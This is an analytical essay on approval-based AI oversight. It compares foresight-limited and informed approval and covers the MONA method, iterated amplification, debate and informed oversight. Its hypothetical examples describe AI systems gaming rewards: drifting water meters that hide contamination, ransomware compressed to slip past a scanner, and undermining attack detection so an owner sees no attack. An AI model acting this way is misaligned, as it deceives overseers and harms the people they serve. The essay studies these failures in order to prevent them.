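# Overseer-limited foresight or the agent's own forecasts: a dilemma for approval-based AI

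## What approval-based AI is and how the choice arises

An approval-based AI is an artificial agent that takes whichever action a human overseer would rate highest. The more familiar design gives the agent a goal, some state of the world to bring about, and lets it work out how. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want), proposed the approval-based design in 2014, hoping to keep most of the usefulness of goal-seeking agents with less of the danger. Much depends on what goes into the overseer's rating, especially whether it reflects her own view of the future or the longer view that a more capable agent might supply.

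### Rewards, values and goals

The vocabulary comes mostly from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step the agent observes its environment, acts, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that leads from what it observes to what it does. Reward scores the present step only. The value function scores the long run: the value of a state, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it, is the reward the agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards. For a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s_0$, Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes this as

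$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the ways things might go when the agent follows $\pi$. The agent's task is to find the policy that makes this sum as large as possible.

Such an agent is far-sighted because it is trained on the sum of its rewards. A chess program rewarded only at checkmate will still learn to give up a queen on move 20 if that tends to win on move 40, even if nobody understands the sacrifice. This does no harm in chess, because the rules define winning exactly. Elsewhere, designers rarely manage to specify exactly what they want, and an agent that pursues a slightly wrong reward over a long horizon may find ways to get it that they would have forbidden had they foreseen them. Researchers use the term reward hacking for getting a high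 reward through behaviour the designer would not want.

### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano sets out his alternative in Arbital's *Approval directed agents* using a human overseer, Hugh, and a machine, Arthur. Arthur's entire decision rule is to estimate the rating Hugh would give each available action "if he considered it at length", and then take the action with the highest expected rating.

For most actions, Arthur predicts the rating Hugh would give instead of asking him for one. This is easiest if Arthur has a question-answering system that can assign a probability to any sentence. For each action, Arthur asks the system what number between 0 and 1 Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide, then picks the action with the highest expected answer. Without such a system, Arthur can learn from the ratings Hugh enters for some actions to predict the ratings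 he would enter for others.

Christiano writes that Hugh should rate one action higher than another if he expects it to have better consequences. Consequences therefore matter a good deal to an approval-directed agent, but they affect its decisions through Hugh's judgement of them. The size of the ratings matters too, because Arthur is usually unsure what Hugh would say. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh can fix this by punishing the disaster heavily and excess caution only lightly. If he gives staying put 0.995 in either case and driving onto a bridge that falls 0, driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur stays put. Hugh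 can also reserve the top rating for whatever was best given what Arthur knew at the time. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both.

In chess, a goal-directed player makes the moves that win, while an approval-directed player makes the moves Hugh thinks are good. Christiano concedes in a companion essay on Arbital that the distinction is not sharp. A person watching a game can have preferences about the move itself (castling looks best), its consequences (the bishop should survive), the result, the respect a win would earn for the research team, and living a fulfilling life. These preferences run from narrow to broad, and he admits that he does not know which differences between them are important. Approval-direction has Hugh rate the single move, at the narrow end of this range, but he can still consider the broader preferences when he rates it.

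### The lesser of two abilities

Christiano acknowledges that the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's, because Arthur makes a decision only if it looks good to both. In chess, Arthur may overlook a strong move. Arthur may also see that the move wins but play something else because it knows Hugh would still call the move a blunder after hours of study. Making Arthur more capable fixes only the first problem. In the limiting case, where Arthur knows exactly what Hugh would say, it does what Hugh would have told it to do, so Hugh's ability sets the limit.

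Such a machine would save Hugh labour, since one Hugh can oversee any number of Arthurs when the rating is hypothetical. The hypothetical Hugh can also be a much better judge than the real one. He can spend longer on each decision than would be practical for anyone in reality. He can rate in finer detail, judging which lines a chess program chooses to explore rather than its final moves, and Christiano thinks a system that Hugh oversees in this way could be much smarter than Hugh. He can have powerful computers, many assistants, and "the benefit of hindsight". Arthur could also advise him in real time, or help him define a better overseer to take his place.

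Everything on this list raises the ceiling on Hugh's judgment, but in different ways. With extra hours and finer detail, the verdict still rests on what Hugh can work out for himself. Hindsight gives him facts he could not have had when Arthur acted. Advice from Arthur may give him conclusions he could never have reached, and it comes from the system he is supposed to be overseeing. Christiano's essay does not distinguish between these aids, but the choice between the two options depends on where one draws the line.

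### Two ways to fill in the rating

Under foresight-limited approval, the overseer rates an action only by the consequences she can foresee and understand herself. Christiano's companion essay describes agents of this type, which "only have as much foresight as the user". If people cannot understand how an action helps them achieve their goals, the agent does not take it. The overseer can use every technology she has, including other agents of the same type, and can spend days on a decision that the agent makes in seconds, but she must ultimately be able to follow the case for the action.

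Informed approval relaxes that last condition. The overseer first receives forecasts better than her own, including the agent's, and then gives her rating. She may approve a plan because a forecaster she has reason to trust predicts that it will go well, even though she could not say why it will. (Idealized approval is a further variant: the rating she would give under conditions that nobody could actually stage, such as full knowledge.)

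Both options have an obvious drawback. An agent under foresight-limited approval gives up every plan whose merits the overseer cannot foresee, while a rival with a less restricted agent can use those plans. Researchers call this loss of usefulness, relative to the best unrestricted design, the alignment tax. Informed approval makes these plans available again. But if the overseer's rating just repeats the agent's own forecast of how well things will turn out, an agent that maximizes the rating picks whatever it forecasts will turn out best. It is then hard to say how the agent differs from the goal-directed machine that Christiano set out to replace.

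### Three senses of outcome optimization

Whether it differs depends on what "optimizing outcomes" means. People use the phrase for at least three things: a way of choosing actions, a way of training an agent, and a kind of motive.

Selection means choosing actions by their forecast results. It is close to what *RL intro*, the opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, calls planning, which means choosing a course of action by considering possible future situations. Any approval-directed agent optimizes outcomes to some degree in this sense, because Hugh rates actions by the consequences he expects. The two options differ only in whose forecasts are used to choose actions and how far ahead those forecasts extend.

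Training is what shapes the agent. If a program has played a million games under a rule that strengthened whatever it did in the games it won, actual results have shaped it thoroughly, even if it never looks a move ahead and plays from something like habit. An agent can also choose by elaborate forecasts without any actual result feeding back into its training. The training method MONA relies on this difference between using forecasts and training on actual results. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) allows the overseer's approval to rest on resource-intensive forecasts, even prediction markets, as long as it doesn't depend on the actual outcome of the agent's actions in the world.

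The last sense, motive, concerns what the agent wants, insofar as a machine can want things. The question is whether it would steer towards certain results in new situations, including ones where its rating does not depend on them. Neither its method of choosing nor its training history settles this. Christiano worries that Arthur, whose visible choices all follow Hugh's ratings, might carry out a calculation because doing so will help it predict Hugh, and so "have goals after all, on the inside". He suggests letting approval govern the internal steps too. Farquhar and colleagues have a similar reservation about their own method. They write that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", it may pursue reward hacks that its training does not directly encourage.

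The purpose of informed approval is selection by far-sighted forecasts. Its definition does not require training on results or giving the agent a motive to bring results about. Whether it tends to lead to either in practice is partly a question for experiment, and calling it "optimization" does not settle the matter.

### Three plans

Suppose an overseer runs a city's water supply, and her agent can carry out one of three plans. Plan A replaces the oldest pipes. Plan B introduces an unusual pumping schedule whose benefits come years later, through effects on pressure and wear that she cannot follow. Plan C switches to a cheaper treatment process that lets contaminants through and also makes the monitoring meters drift, so the records she reads afterwards show exceptionally clean water.

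| Plan | Value she forecasts herself | True value | Value she would report afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 4 | −20 | 12 |

The true value is the value she would give the plan if she were fully informed. The scale is arbitrary, and only the comparisons matter.

With foresight-limited approval, the overseer relies on her own forecasts. She gives plan A the top rating of 5, the agent carries it out, and the city gains 4. With informed approval, if the agent's forecasts of true value are accurate, plan B gets the top rating and the city gains 9. Caution leaves the city 5 points worse off in this example because the overseer foresees only 3 of plan B's 9 points and chooses plan A, which she slightly overrates.

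If the rating instead depends on what she will report once the results are in, plan C gets the highest rating, 12. But the city loses 20 under plan C, which is 24 points worse than under plan A and 29 worse than under plan B.

A rating can come to depend on her later report in more than one way. She might hold back her verdict until the records arrive and let the designers train the agent on it. Or she might rate today, using the agent's prediction of what she will say then. The prediction involves no waiting, and it can be flawless: she really will report 12. It is a correct forecast of the report and a disastrous guide to the water. Christiano's version in which Arthur learns from examples runs close to this, since a clever enough Arthur, he notes, eventually learns that "approval" refers to whatever Hugh will enter retroactively. He expects that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate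 those entries. Plan C requires no such effort. The drifting meters may be a mere side effect of the cheap process, and the plan wins because it has the highest number in the last column. (Farquhar and colleagues built a simple real counterpart, a grid world in which an agent can block a camera and then score twice.)

The numbers in the example make both options look a little better than they should. Foresight-limited approval avoids plan C by only one point, and the overseer doesn't know about the harm. She thinks the plan is worth 4, and would have chosen it if she had thought it was worth 6. Informed approval reaches 9 only because the example stipulates that the forecasts are accurate about true value.

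That stipulation is hard to check from inside the example, because the true value and the later report are the same number for plans A and B. Suppose the overseer tests her agent in the natural way, by comparing its forecasts with what she ends up reporting, and all the test cases resemble A and B. An agent that forecasts true value and an agent that forecasts her report will then both score perfectly. Their forecasts differ only on plans like C, where the records she would use to score them are wrong.

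## The case for approving only what the overseer can foresee

An overseer who can't tell whether an agent is forecasting clean water or only clean records can still decline to rely on its forecasts. She rates each action by the consequences she can foresee herself, and accepts that good plans whose results she can't foresee will go unused. Defenders of this option think the benefits are large. They argue that an agent limited to her foresight tends to go wrong in ways she can notice and repair, and that training can remove the reward for exceeding that limit even where she couldn't detect that the agent had done so.

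### Robustness through limited foresight

Christiano calls an agent "act-based" if it works from its user's short-term preferences about what to do next. Approval-directed agents and agents that imitate the user are both act-based. They foresee only as far as the user does, and Christiano thinks this is in some sense why they are robust.

By robust he means that the agent can misunderstand people quite badly and still behave acceptably. It needs only a vague idea of humans to guess that its user would not approve of its killing her. Christiano pictures the possible interpretations of human preferences as a landscape with a huge crater around the right one. An agent that lands anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and refrain from manipulating her, and those habits let her correct the remaining errors over time. The essay *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*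 gives honesty as an example: such an agent would not lie to its supervisors, because they would not want it to. The essay also warns that this sounds much simpler than it is. (IDA, or Iterated Distillation and Amplification, is the family of training methods with which Christiano hoped to build these agents.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that a machine might generalize wrongly about what people approve of. It might conclude that humans approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, define utility slightly wrong, and kill its users because doing so maximizes expected utility under that definition. Christiano replied that any human would find this a comically bad prediction, so the question is how easily a machine would see that it is bad. He allowed that the error may look obvious to us only because we are humans predicting other humans.

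Ryan Carey, another alignment researcher, raised a problem that is harder to answer. Actions close to what people ordinarily do may well be safe even if the agent's model of approval is slightly wrong. But an agent that searches all possible actions for the highest rating has no reason to stay close to ordinary behaviour, and it may find an extreme action that the model overrates. The crater is reassuring if errors scatter at random around the right answer, but much less so if the agent's way of choosing actions favours them. Christiano's best reply is his proposal to let approval govern the agent's internal steps as well, since Hugh would not approve of a search for mistakes in his own ratings.

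### What happens when the rating is wrong

In his essay for Arbital, Christiano also claims that approval-direction fails gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur does half-hearted work, and somebody soon notices unless Hugh has approved of actions that hide the problem. If Arthur is smarter than Hugh expected, the only drawback is that Arthur cannot use all of its intelligence, which Christiano thinks trial and error can fix.

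A goal-directed agent with the wrong goal is worse than a flawed approval-directed agent, because it has a motive to hide the mistake so that it can keep its goal. An approval-directed agent will look for flaws in its own design if its overseer wants it to. Christiano allows for an exception if the designers accidentally specify another intelligent overseer in place of Hugh, the intended one. That overseer will approve of actions that merely look reasonable to Hugh, since otherwise Hugh would fix the bug. But Christiano expects a botched specification of Hugh to fail harmlessly in most cases, without producing an overseer as intelligent as Hugh.

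Rohin Shah, later the senior author of MONA, used this argument to compare approval with reward in a 2020 exchange with Richard Ngo, a critic of myopic training. Shah argued that small errors in a reward can make a catastrophe the best-rewarded outcome, whereas small errors in approval seldom do. Most simple rewards, pursued over a long horizon, encourage convergent instrumental subgoals, which are intermediate aims, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown, that help with almost any final goal. This can happen even if the designer never thought of those aims. Approval encourages such an aim only if the overseer looks at a step towards it and rates that step well.

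Shah's example is a well-known program for a boat-racing game that learned to circle and collect points instead of racing. A human rating its actions would not have approved of the circling. Shah conceded that a human assigning the rewards in person would probably have prevented it too, so the example supports the narrower claim that people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards. Ngo replied that an overseer who approves of actions for their expected results will end up encouraging the same subgoals.

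The overseer rejected Plan C by a single point, so a small error in her rating would have let one bad plan through. Shah's claim about small errors still holds in a limited form, because that error would not reward the agent for contaminating water in general or for looking for more ways to corrupt the meters. How reassuring this is depends on how much harm a single approved action can do.

Shah's other argument starts from the need for somebody to predict an action's long-term effects, since nobody can wait a hundred years to score it. In ordinary training the agent makes these predictions, and its designers cannot trust it to choose by what they consider good. Either the overseer must predict the effects instead, possibly with the agent's help, or researchers must find another way to make the agent's choices trustworthy, and Shah knew of no good one.

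He attached two conditions. He agreed that asking people for approval would be a significant handicap if they could specify a reward correctly. And he was mainly picturing an overseer more capable than the agent, for instance because she has AI assistants and works more slowly. He saw little reason to expect myopic training to generalize better than ordinary reinforcement learning when the agent is more capable than its overseer, which is when the choice between her foresight and the agent's becomes pressing.

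### MONA's three objectives

MONA tries to address that situation. It compares the strategies people understand to ground lit by a spotlight. Scalable oversight, a group of methods for helping people judge work they could not judge unaided, tries to widen the beam, while MONA leaves it as it is and removes the training incentive to use strategies outside it.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two sources of foresight. Ordinary reinforcement learning gets most of its power from "foresight-via-optimization", in which the agent learns whatever early moves lead to a high total reward, whether or not anyone understands why. MONA relies entirely on "foresight-via-reward", in which the overseer thinks ahead and gives a higher reward now to actions she expects to be useful later.

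The ordinary objective is to choose, in each state $s_i$, the action $a$ that maximizes immediate reward plus expected later reward:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\,r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\cdots+\gamma^{T-i}\,r_T\big]\Big)$$

Here $r_{i+1},\ldots,r_T$ are the rewards of the later steps, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much they count. The myopic objective drops them, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to zero:

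$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\, r(s_i,a)$$

An agent trained this way has no incentive to prepare for anything, so on most tasks it would be harmless and useless. MONA therefore adds the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Writing $r^I$ for the immediate reward and $r^A$ for this approval, the objective becomes

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\left(r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\right)$$

This approach aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high total score through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Suppose an agent first decides how to maintain water meters, which earns no immediate score, and then chooses a treatment process, which is scored on the meter readings. Standard treatment scores 5 whether or not the meters are accurate. The cheap process scores −20 with accurate meters and 12 with meters that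 miss the contaminants. Plan C is to recalibrate the meters so that they miss the contaminants and then use the cheap process. The overseer has never imagined this plan, so she sees no use in the odd recalibration and rates it 0, while she rates a routine service 1.

| First action | Immediate reward | Overseer's approval | Best later score | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
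| Service the meters | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Recalibrate so that they miss contaminants | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Under the ordinary objective (with $\gamma=1$), the agent learns to spoil the meters and then the water. The total it maximizes includes the overseer's approval, but one point of approval cannot outweigh seven points of later score. Under MONA, the agent services the meters, and once they are accurate, its incentives favor standard treatment. The overseer doesn't have to discover the scheme, as long as she judges its first step less useful than servicing the meters.

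MONA predicts that this will usually happen. David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2025 that the opening moves of a multi-step hack tend to look weird for the task, so a rater will score them lower even without knowing what they are for. Filan asked what happens if the rater gives the hack's opening move and an ordinary move the same score. Lindner answered that training would then push in neither direction, and the result would depend on what the model was already inclined to do. The protection therefore depends on the rater scoring the hack's opening move lower, though the difference can be small.

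The example also shows why rating individual steps is not enough. "Process supervision" means training with step-by-step feedback, but many versions add up the ratings and let later ones influence earlier actions. An agent trained that way learns to look good at each step while still working towards a high total. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues therefore gave both agents identical feedback and varied only whether later rewards affected earlier actions.

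Limiting an agent to strategies the overseer understands need not limit it to what she could do herself. She may recognize a good research proposal that she would never have written. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this for an overseer who rates each action by the value she would expect if an expert took over afterwards. If her ratings are exact, then in every state

$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s)\geq V_{\text{expert}}(s),$$

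so the agent does at least as well as the expert. An imitator would copy the expert's choice, while the MONA agent takes whichever action the expert's own continuation makes best. The guarantee is in terms of the measured reward, however, and MONA is meant for cases where designers distrust that measure.

### What the control theorem proves

The main theoretical result concerns incentives. An agent has a control incentive over some quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. Theorem 3.1 states that when a MONA agent takes action $a_i$, it has a control incentive over

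$$s_i,\quad r_i^I,\quad r_i^A \qquad\text{but not over}\qquad s_{i+1},\ldots,s_T,\quad r_{i+1},\ldots,r_T.$$

An ordinary agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from $i$ to $T$. (In the theorem, $s_i$ is the state that the action directly affects.)

The proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A control incentive exists exactly where a path runs from the action, through the quantity in question, to something that counts towards the agent's score. For an ordinary agent such a path reaches every later reward:

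$$a_i\to s_i\to s_{i+1}\to\cdots\to s_j\to r_j$$

A MONA agent's score for $a_i$ does not include later rewards, so the agent gains nothing by using $a_i$ to reach a state where it could collect them. Even if the agent understands how to set up a hack, its training objective does not reward it for doing so.

The approval $r_i^A$ is one of the things the agent has an incentive to control. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can therefore gain by convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well. Letting the agent explain itself before she rates the action could reveal good plans she would have missed, but they note that it can also make this single-step hacking more likely.

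A less obvious gap is that the proof still holds if the overseer rates an action on a forecast, however accurate. It requires that no arrow run from later events back to the approval, which rules out waiting for results but not predicting them. Another theorem in the paper covers the extreme case, in which approval equals the exact future value under the best possible policy. The MONA agent then ends up with an optimal policy for the original reward. The paper presents this as proof that MONA need not, in principle, lose any performance. But if the original reward is flawed, its optimal policy includes the hacks. In the water example, an overseer who rated the first step by an accurate forecast of later meter readings would give the recalibration 12 and the service 5, and the agent would spoil the meters with her approval.

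So the case for MONA cannot rest on Theorem 3.1 alone, because safety also depends on the overseer not passing a flawed score back to the agent through her rating. Filan described the danger as a middle zone of knowledge, where the overseer can foresee the high readings but not what is wrong with them. An overseer who does not foresee the readings gives the recalibration no credit, and one who understands how it produces them rejects it. Lindner accepted this description but thought the middle zone less likely than either side of it, while agreeing that a prediction market could put her there. For a defender of foresight-limited approval, this is perhaps the best reason to insist that the overseer understand how an action helps as well as whether it will score well.

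### Why single steps are the easier problem

MONA exchanges one problem for another, which is worthwhile only if people can judge single actions better than long plans. Farquhar and colleagues offer several reasons to think they can. A single action gives the agent fewer ways to undermine its own evaluation. Over many steps, it can tamper with the tools the overseer will use later, or move into situations so unfamiliar that she stops trusting her judgement and relies on metrics instead. Designers can also choose steps small enough to limit the damage any one can do. Farquhar and colleagues expect single-step hacks to produce mostly useless behaviour, which is a milder failure than a long plan to gain resources or influence.

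The usual alternative is to watch for bad behaviour and adjust the reward when it appears. This works only if someone can recognize the behaviour, devise a fix and replace the agent before serious harm occurs. Training against a monitor can make things worse. In a hypothetical case from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent trained to make money discovers ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code on its way out. If the designers then penalize the agent for each alarm, ordinary training may teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The paper compares this to using a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria. A MONA agent gains nothing by compressing the code, because compression does not make the action look more useful to the overseer.

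### The limits its authors state

The MONA paper calls its method "not a silver bullet". MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking, such as a chatbot flattering a user's opinions. In the paper's programming task, the agent could write code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer, with no planning across steps. A penalty on long programs, separate from MONA, discouraged this. The method also requires designers to choose a step size. Lindner's rule is to take the largest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan from which people could not recover. Nobody knows how short that step would have to be for a strongly superhuman system, but it might be very short.

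Removing an incentive also does not guarantee that the behaviour never occurs. If the water meters drifted because of a manufacturing fault, the MONA agent would choose the cheap process in the second step, since 12 is more than 5. Farquhar and colleagues call this finding a hack "by accident" and consider it much less dangerous than training that searches for one. More foresight does not always earn more reward, either. They construct a three-step problem in which an agent optimizing one step ahead earns 91 and an agent optimizing two steps ahead earns −91. An agent might also acquire goals that differ from its reward and take an action that commits its future self to them, which the theorem does not rule out.

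Almost by definition, a MONA agent also earns less measured reward than one trained to maximize total reward. It would probably never learn a move as surprising as AlphaGo's Move 37.

For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of their day. They judged that developers could still detect and patch most reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, though they expected that to change as systems improved. They wrote that designers may need MONA sooner if they cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures of some safety property and do not trust their monitor to catch them all. They gave this advice in the first version of the paper, in January 2025, and repeated it in a later version, which added open-source code and an inconclusive experiment with auctions but kept the objective, the theorem and the stated limits. They published the work at the International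 Conference on Machine Learning that July.

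## The case for approval that uses better forecasts than the overseer's own

MONA's limits matter most for decisions whose results are far in the future. In an essay on reward engineering (turning what people want into a training signal), Christiano gives the example of an agent that should support basic science because the research will eventually improve cancer treatment. As in Shah's argument, somebody has to predict such distant effects when rating the action, and an unaided overseer may predict them badly.

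Better forecasts might also make approval safer. With an accurate forecast, the overseer would have rated plan C at −20, far below plan A instead of one point below it. Her own foresight gave her little protection against plan C, because a cheaper treatment process looks sensible, unlike a strange recalibration of the meters.

Part of her trouble with the distant future is noise, and Christiano has a partial remedy for that. Suppose she has to rate giving Alice a cup of coffee by its effect on Alice's happiness a year from now. If she estimates Alice's happiness with the coffee, then without it, and subtracts, her errors will swamp the tiny difference. He suggests that she compare the two actions directly with a function $C$ that satisfies

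$$C(a,a')=-C(a',a),$$

where a positive $C(a,a')$ means that $a$ is better. Two agents each propose an action, and each receives the comparison from its own side as its reward. At the equilibrium of this game, neither proposes anything clearly worse than an alternative it could have thought of. But comparison only helps an overseer who can tell which option is better. If she can't, she needs knowledge from somewhere else: from helpers, from the agent itself, or from a prediction of what she would conclude under ideal conditions.

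### An overseer with helpers

Iterated amplification is Christiano's procedure for strengthening the overseer in stages. It starts with a person, $H$, and a weak agent, $A_0$. In the amplification step, $H$ receives many copies of $A_0$. To answer a hard question, such as how good the unusual pumping schedule in plan B is, she splits it into smaller ones for the copies to answer. She might ask how the pressure changes at a particular junction, how fast a pipe of that type wears at that pressure, and whether the meters could be wrong. She then combines their answers. The group is slow and uses a lot of computation, but it should judge better than $H$ or $A_0$ could alone.

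In the distillation step, a new agent, $A_1$, learns to do quickly what the group does slowly. It can imitate the group, or, in the approval-based version, learn by reinforcement from the group's ratings. Then $H$ receives copies of $A_1$ and the cycle repeats:

$$A_n=\text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}(H,A_{n-1})\big)$$

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, improves in a similar way. A fast network suggests a move, and a slow search through possible continuations usually finds a better one. Training the network to match the search's results makes the next search stronger. An important difference is that the rules of chess determine who has won, whereas a group of assistants forecasting pipe wear has no such rules for judging its forecasts.

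The human, Hugh, has little to do in the later stages. *My understanding of how IDA works* describes a team of copies of $A_{n-1}$, coordinated by one of them, that produces the ratings for the next agent. The copies try to match what Hugh would say if he had a huge amount of time, tools for correcting errors and a team of philosophical advisers. They may still ask Hugh about his tastes, such as whether he likes chocolate, but none of their questions assumes he understands the overall strategy. The forecasts come from the earlier agents. Whether this still counts as foresight-limited approval depends on whether "the overseer" means Hugh or the whole group, because the group can follow the case for plan B, while Hugh may only be able to check individual parts of it that he picks.

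Shah relied on this enlarged overseer when Ngo asked how approval could ever train an agent to play Go at a superhuman level. The purpose of amplification and debate, he answered, is to keep the overseer more powerful than the agent in training. The agent then never has to exceed its overseer, though it can far exceed any human:

$$\text{unaided human} \;<\; A_n \;<\; \text{Amplify}(H,A_{n-1})$$

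The agent can even surprise the overseer by finding strategies that she would have found only with more time. The group's ratings need not be prohibitively expensive. Christiano thinks that if the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the agent, she should rate fewer than a tenth of its actions, and the agent should learn to generalize from those ratings.

Debate helps the overseer by giving the agent an opponent. Two agents take turns arguing for and against an action, and the overseer judges who wins. Each agent can win only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Shah describes the judge and one debater together as the overseer of the other debater, which means that each debater's overseer includes an agent as capable as the debater itself.

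Debate is especially attractive for long-range questions. Whether a chess move wins depends on far more continuations than any judge could review. But if one debater claims that the move wins, the other names the best reply, and they continue in turn, the judge only has to look at the final position of a single line of play. In the idealized model of Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in the class NP if someone gives her a written proof, and any problem in the class PSPACE if she watches two perfect debaters. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

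But a water supply has no final position to inspect. A debate about plan B may end in a disputed claim about wear in year 15, which the overseer has to weigh as best she can. Ngo expected debates about actions to work much better if the judge could refer to what happened afterwards, but that would make the overseer's approval depend on results again.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues made a related proposal, in which people judge results, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They proposed that agents trained with one round of human feedback should help the user evaluate the next, more capable agent. They assume that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. This assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be as hard as finding it, but they think it holds again once the user also asks for an explanation.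 They are less hopeful about feedback on the value of single actions, because the user must already know roughly what the best behaviour is, so agents that follow such feedback seldom become strongly superhuman. The helpers in an approval-based design therefore have a harder job than those in Leike and colleagues' scheme, since they have to establish what an action is worth before its outcome is visible.

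Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, doubts that any of this will succeed. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, he predicts that systems built by amplification would be too weak to matter much, either as a danger or as a protection. He still likes the idea of having the present overseer judge each plan, because a plan to brainwash her appals her today, even though she would approve of it once it had succeeded. But an agent may consider billions of plans, so a learned copy of her would have to do the judging inside the agent, and that copy would have only her knowledge. If an agent designing nanotechnology considered exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances" (Byrnes's invented jargon), the copy could not interpret the phrase, and Byrnes offers no solution to this problem.

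Amplification is meant to supply the missing knowledge. It can do so only if hard questions break into parts that weaker agents can answer, and if each generation of helpers stays trustworthy enough to judge the next. Christiano adds the stronger condition that the helpers together must know everything the new agent knows, even if they are cleverer than it in general, because any gap in their knowledge may make a bad action look good.

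### Showing her the agent's forecasts

The agent could close some of that gap by telling the overseer what it knows. Under informed approval, it forecasts a gain of 9 for plan B and gives whatever reasons it can before she rates the plan. She would have given plan B a 3 on her own, so her rating now depends mostly on the agent's forecast. She still decides how far to believe the forecast and whether she wants the predicted results.

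Using a better forecast than the overseer's own helps if the forecast is accurate about what she cares about and includes whatever would change her mind. Accuracy alone isn't enough, since a correct forecast of lower costs under plan C could leave out the contaminants.

Christiano suggested rewarding the agent for informative explanations. William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, describes the scheme: the agent chooses an action $a$ and an explanation $x$ together so as to maximize

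$$R(a,x)+k\,I(x,a),$$

where $R$ is the overseer's evaluation and $I$ measures how much the explanation reveals about the action. (The weight $k$ is added here to show the trade-off.) The trouble, as Saunders points out, comes when a good explanation would lower her evaluation of the action.

Invented numbers for the water plans illustrate how awkward this is. Let $I$ run from 0 to 1. The agent can explain plan A completely. It can convince the overseer that plan B is worth 9, but can convey only half of what matters about it. For plan C, it can either present the forecast records alone, which earns a rating of 12 and no bonus, or admit the contamination.

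| Proposal | Rating | Total if $k=4$ | Total if $k=7$ | Total if $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fully explained | 5 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| B, half explained | 9 | 11 | 12.5 | 14 |
| C, contamination omitted | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| C, fully explained | −20 | −16 | −13 | −10 |

A small bonus leads the agent to propose plan C without mentioning the contamination, and a large one leads it to give up the best plan for one that is easier to explain. The agent proposes plan B only if the bonus is between 6 and 8, and an overseer who could work out that range would already know about the contamination. She would also need a way to measure how much an explanation reveals about matters she doesn't understand, and finding one is most of the original problem.

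Whether the agent would forecast honestly is a separate problem. Even an honest agent may be unable to explain what it knows if its knowledge consists of patterns too complex to put into words.

### When an action works and nobody knows why

In 2019, in the comments on the reward engineering essay, computer scientist Wei Dai asked Christiano why an overseer couldn't simply give a low rating to any action whose rationale she didn't understand. This would limit the agent to her level, but amplification could raise that level later. Alternatively, the agent could supply its rationale as a hint.

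Christiano imagined an action, X, that leads to good results in practice for reasons that are very hard to discover. He thought such regularities were probably important to how humans act intelligently. An overseer who rejects everything she doesn't understand can never allow X. Amplification may not fix this, because by the time her helpers are clever enough to explain X, the agent will have found a more sophisticated action, Y, that only a still cleverer agent could explain. Hints aren't enough either, because sometimes the overseer needs to hear why an action is bad, which leads towards debate, and sometimes the agent knows something only through complicated regularities in its training data that no hint would convey.

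Dai replied that the overseer needn't understand X in that sense. She could look at the record, see that X works, and approve it. He guessed that the real obstacle was memory, since the agent has absorbed everything in its training, while the overseer makes each decision without that background. Perhaps she could have access to the training data too.

Christiano accepted that access to the data gives some hope, but saw no guarantee that the overseer could use it as effectively as the agent does. Training repeatedly adjusts the agent to improve its results, and this builds an ability to reason about the world that explicitly studying the same data might not reproduce. His more important objection was to approving X because it seemed to work before. The agent may again know something the overseer doesn't, including why the apparent success was not a success.

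His example was an AI that protects a computer system and whose owner rewards it whenever there seems to have been no attack. The AI looks for actions that will lead the owner to conclude that there was no attack, such as undermining the means of detection. A record of such actions would look excellent. Plan C would build up the same kind of record, since the meters would show clean water every year it continued.

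Dai then proposed a different test, in which the overseer asks how much she would approve of the action if she had thought of it herself. She would sometimes approve of actions with bad consequences that she hadn't foreseen, but the same would happen if she made every decision without an AI. Christiano disagreed, arguing that when people make sophisticated decisions themselves, they understand why those decisions work, unless they found them by luck or by a very powerful search. He considers powerful searches dangerous for the same reason.

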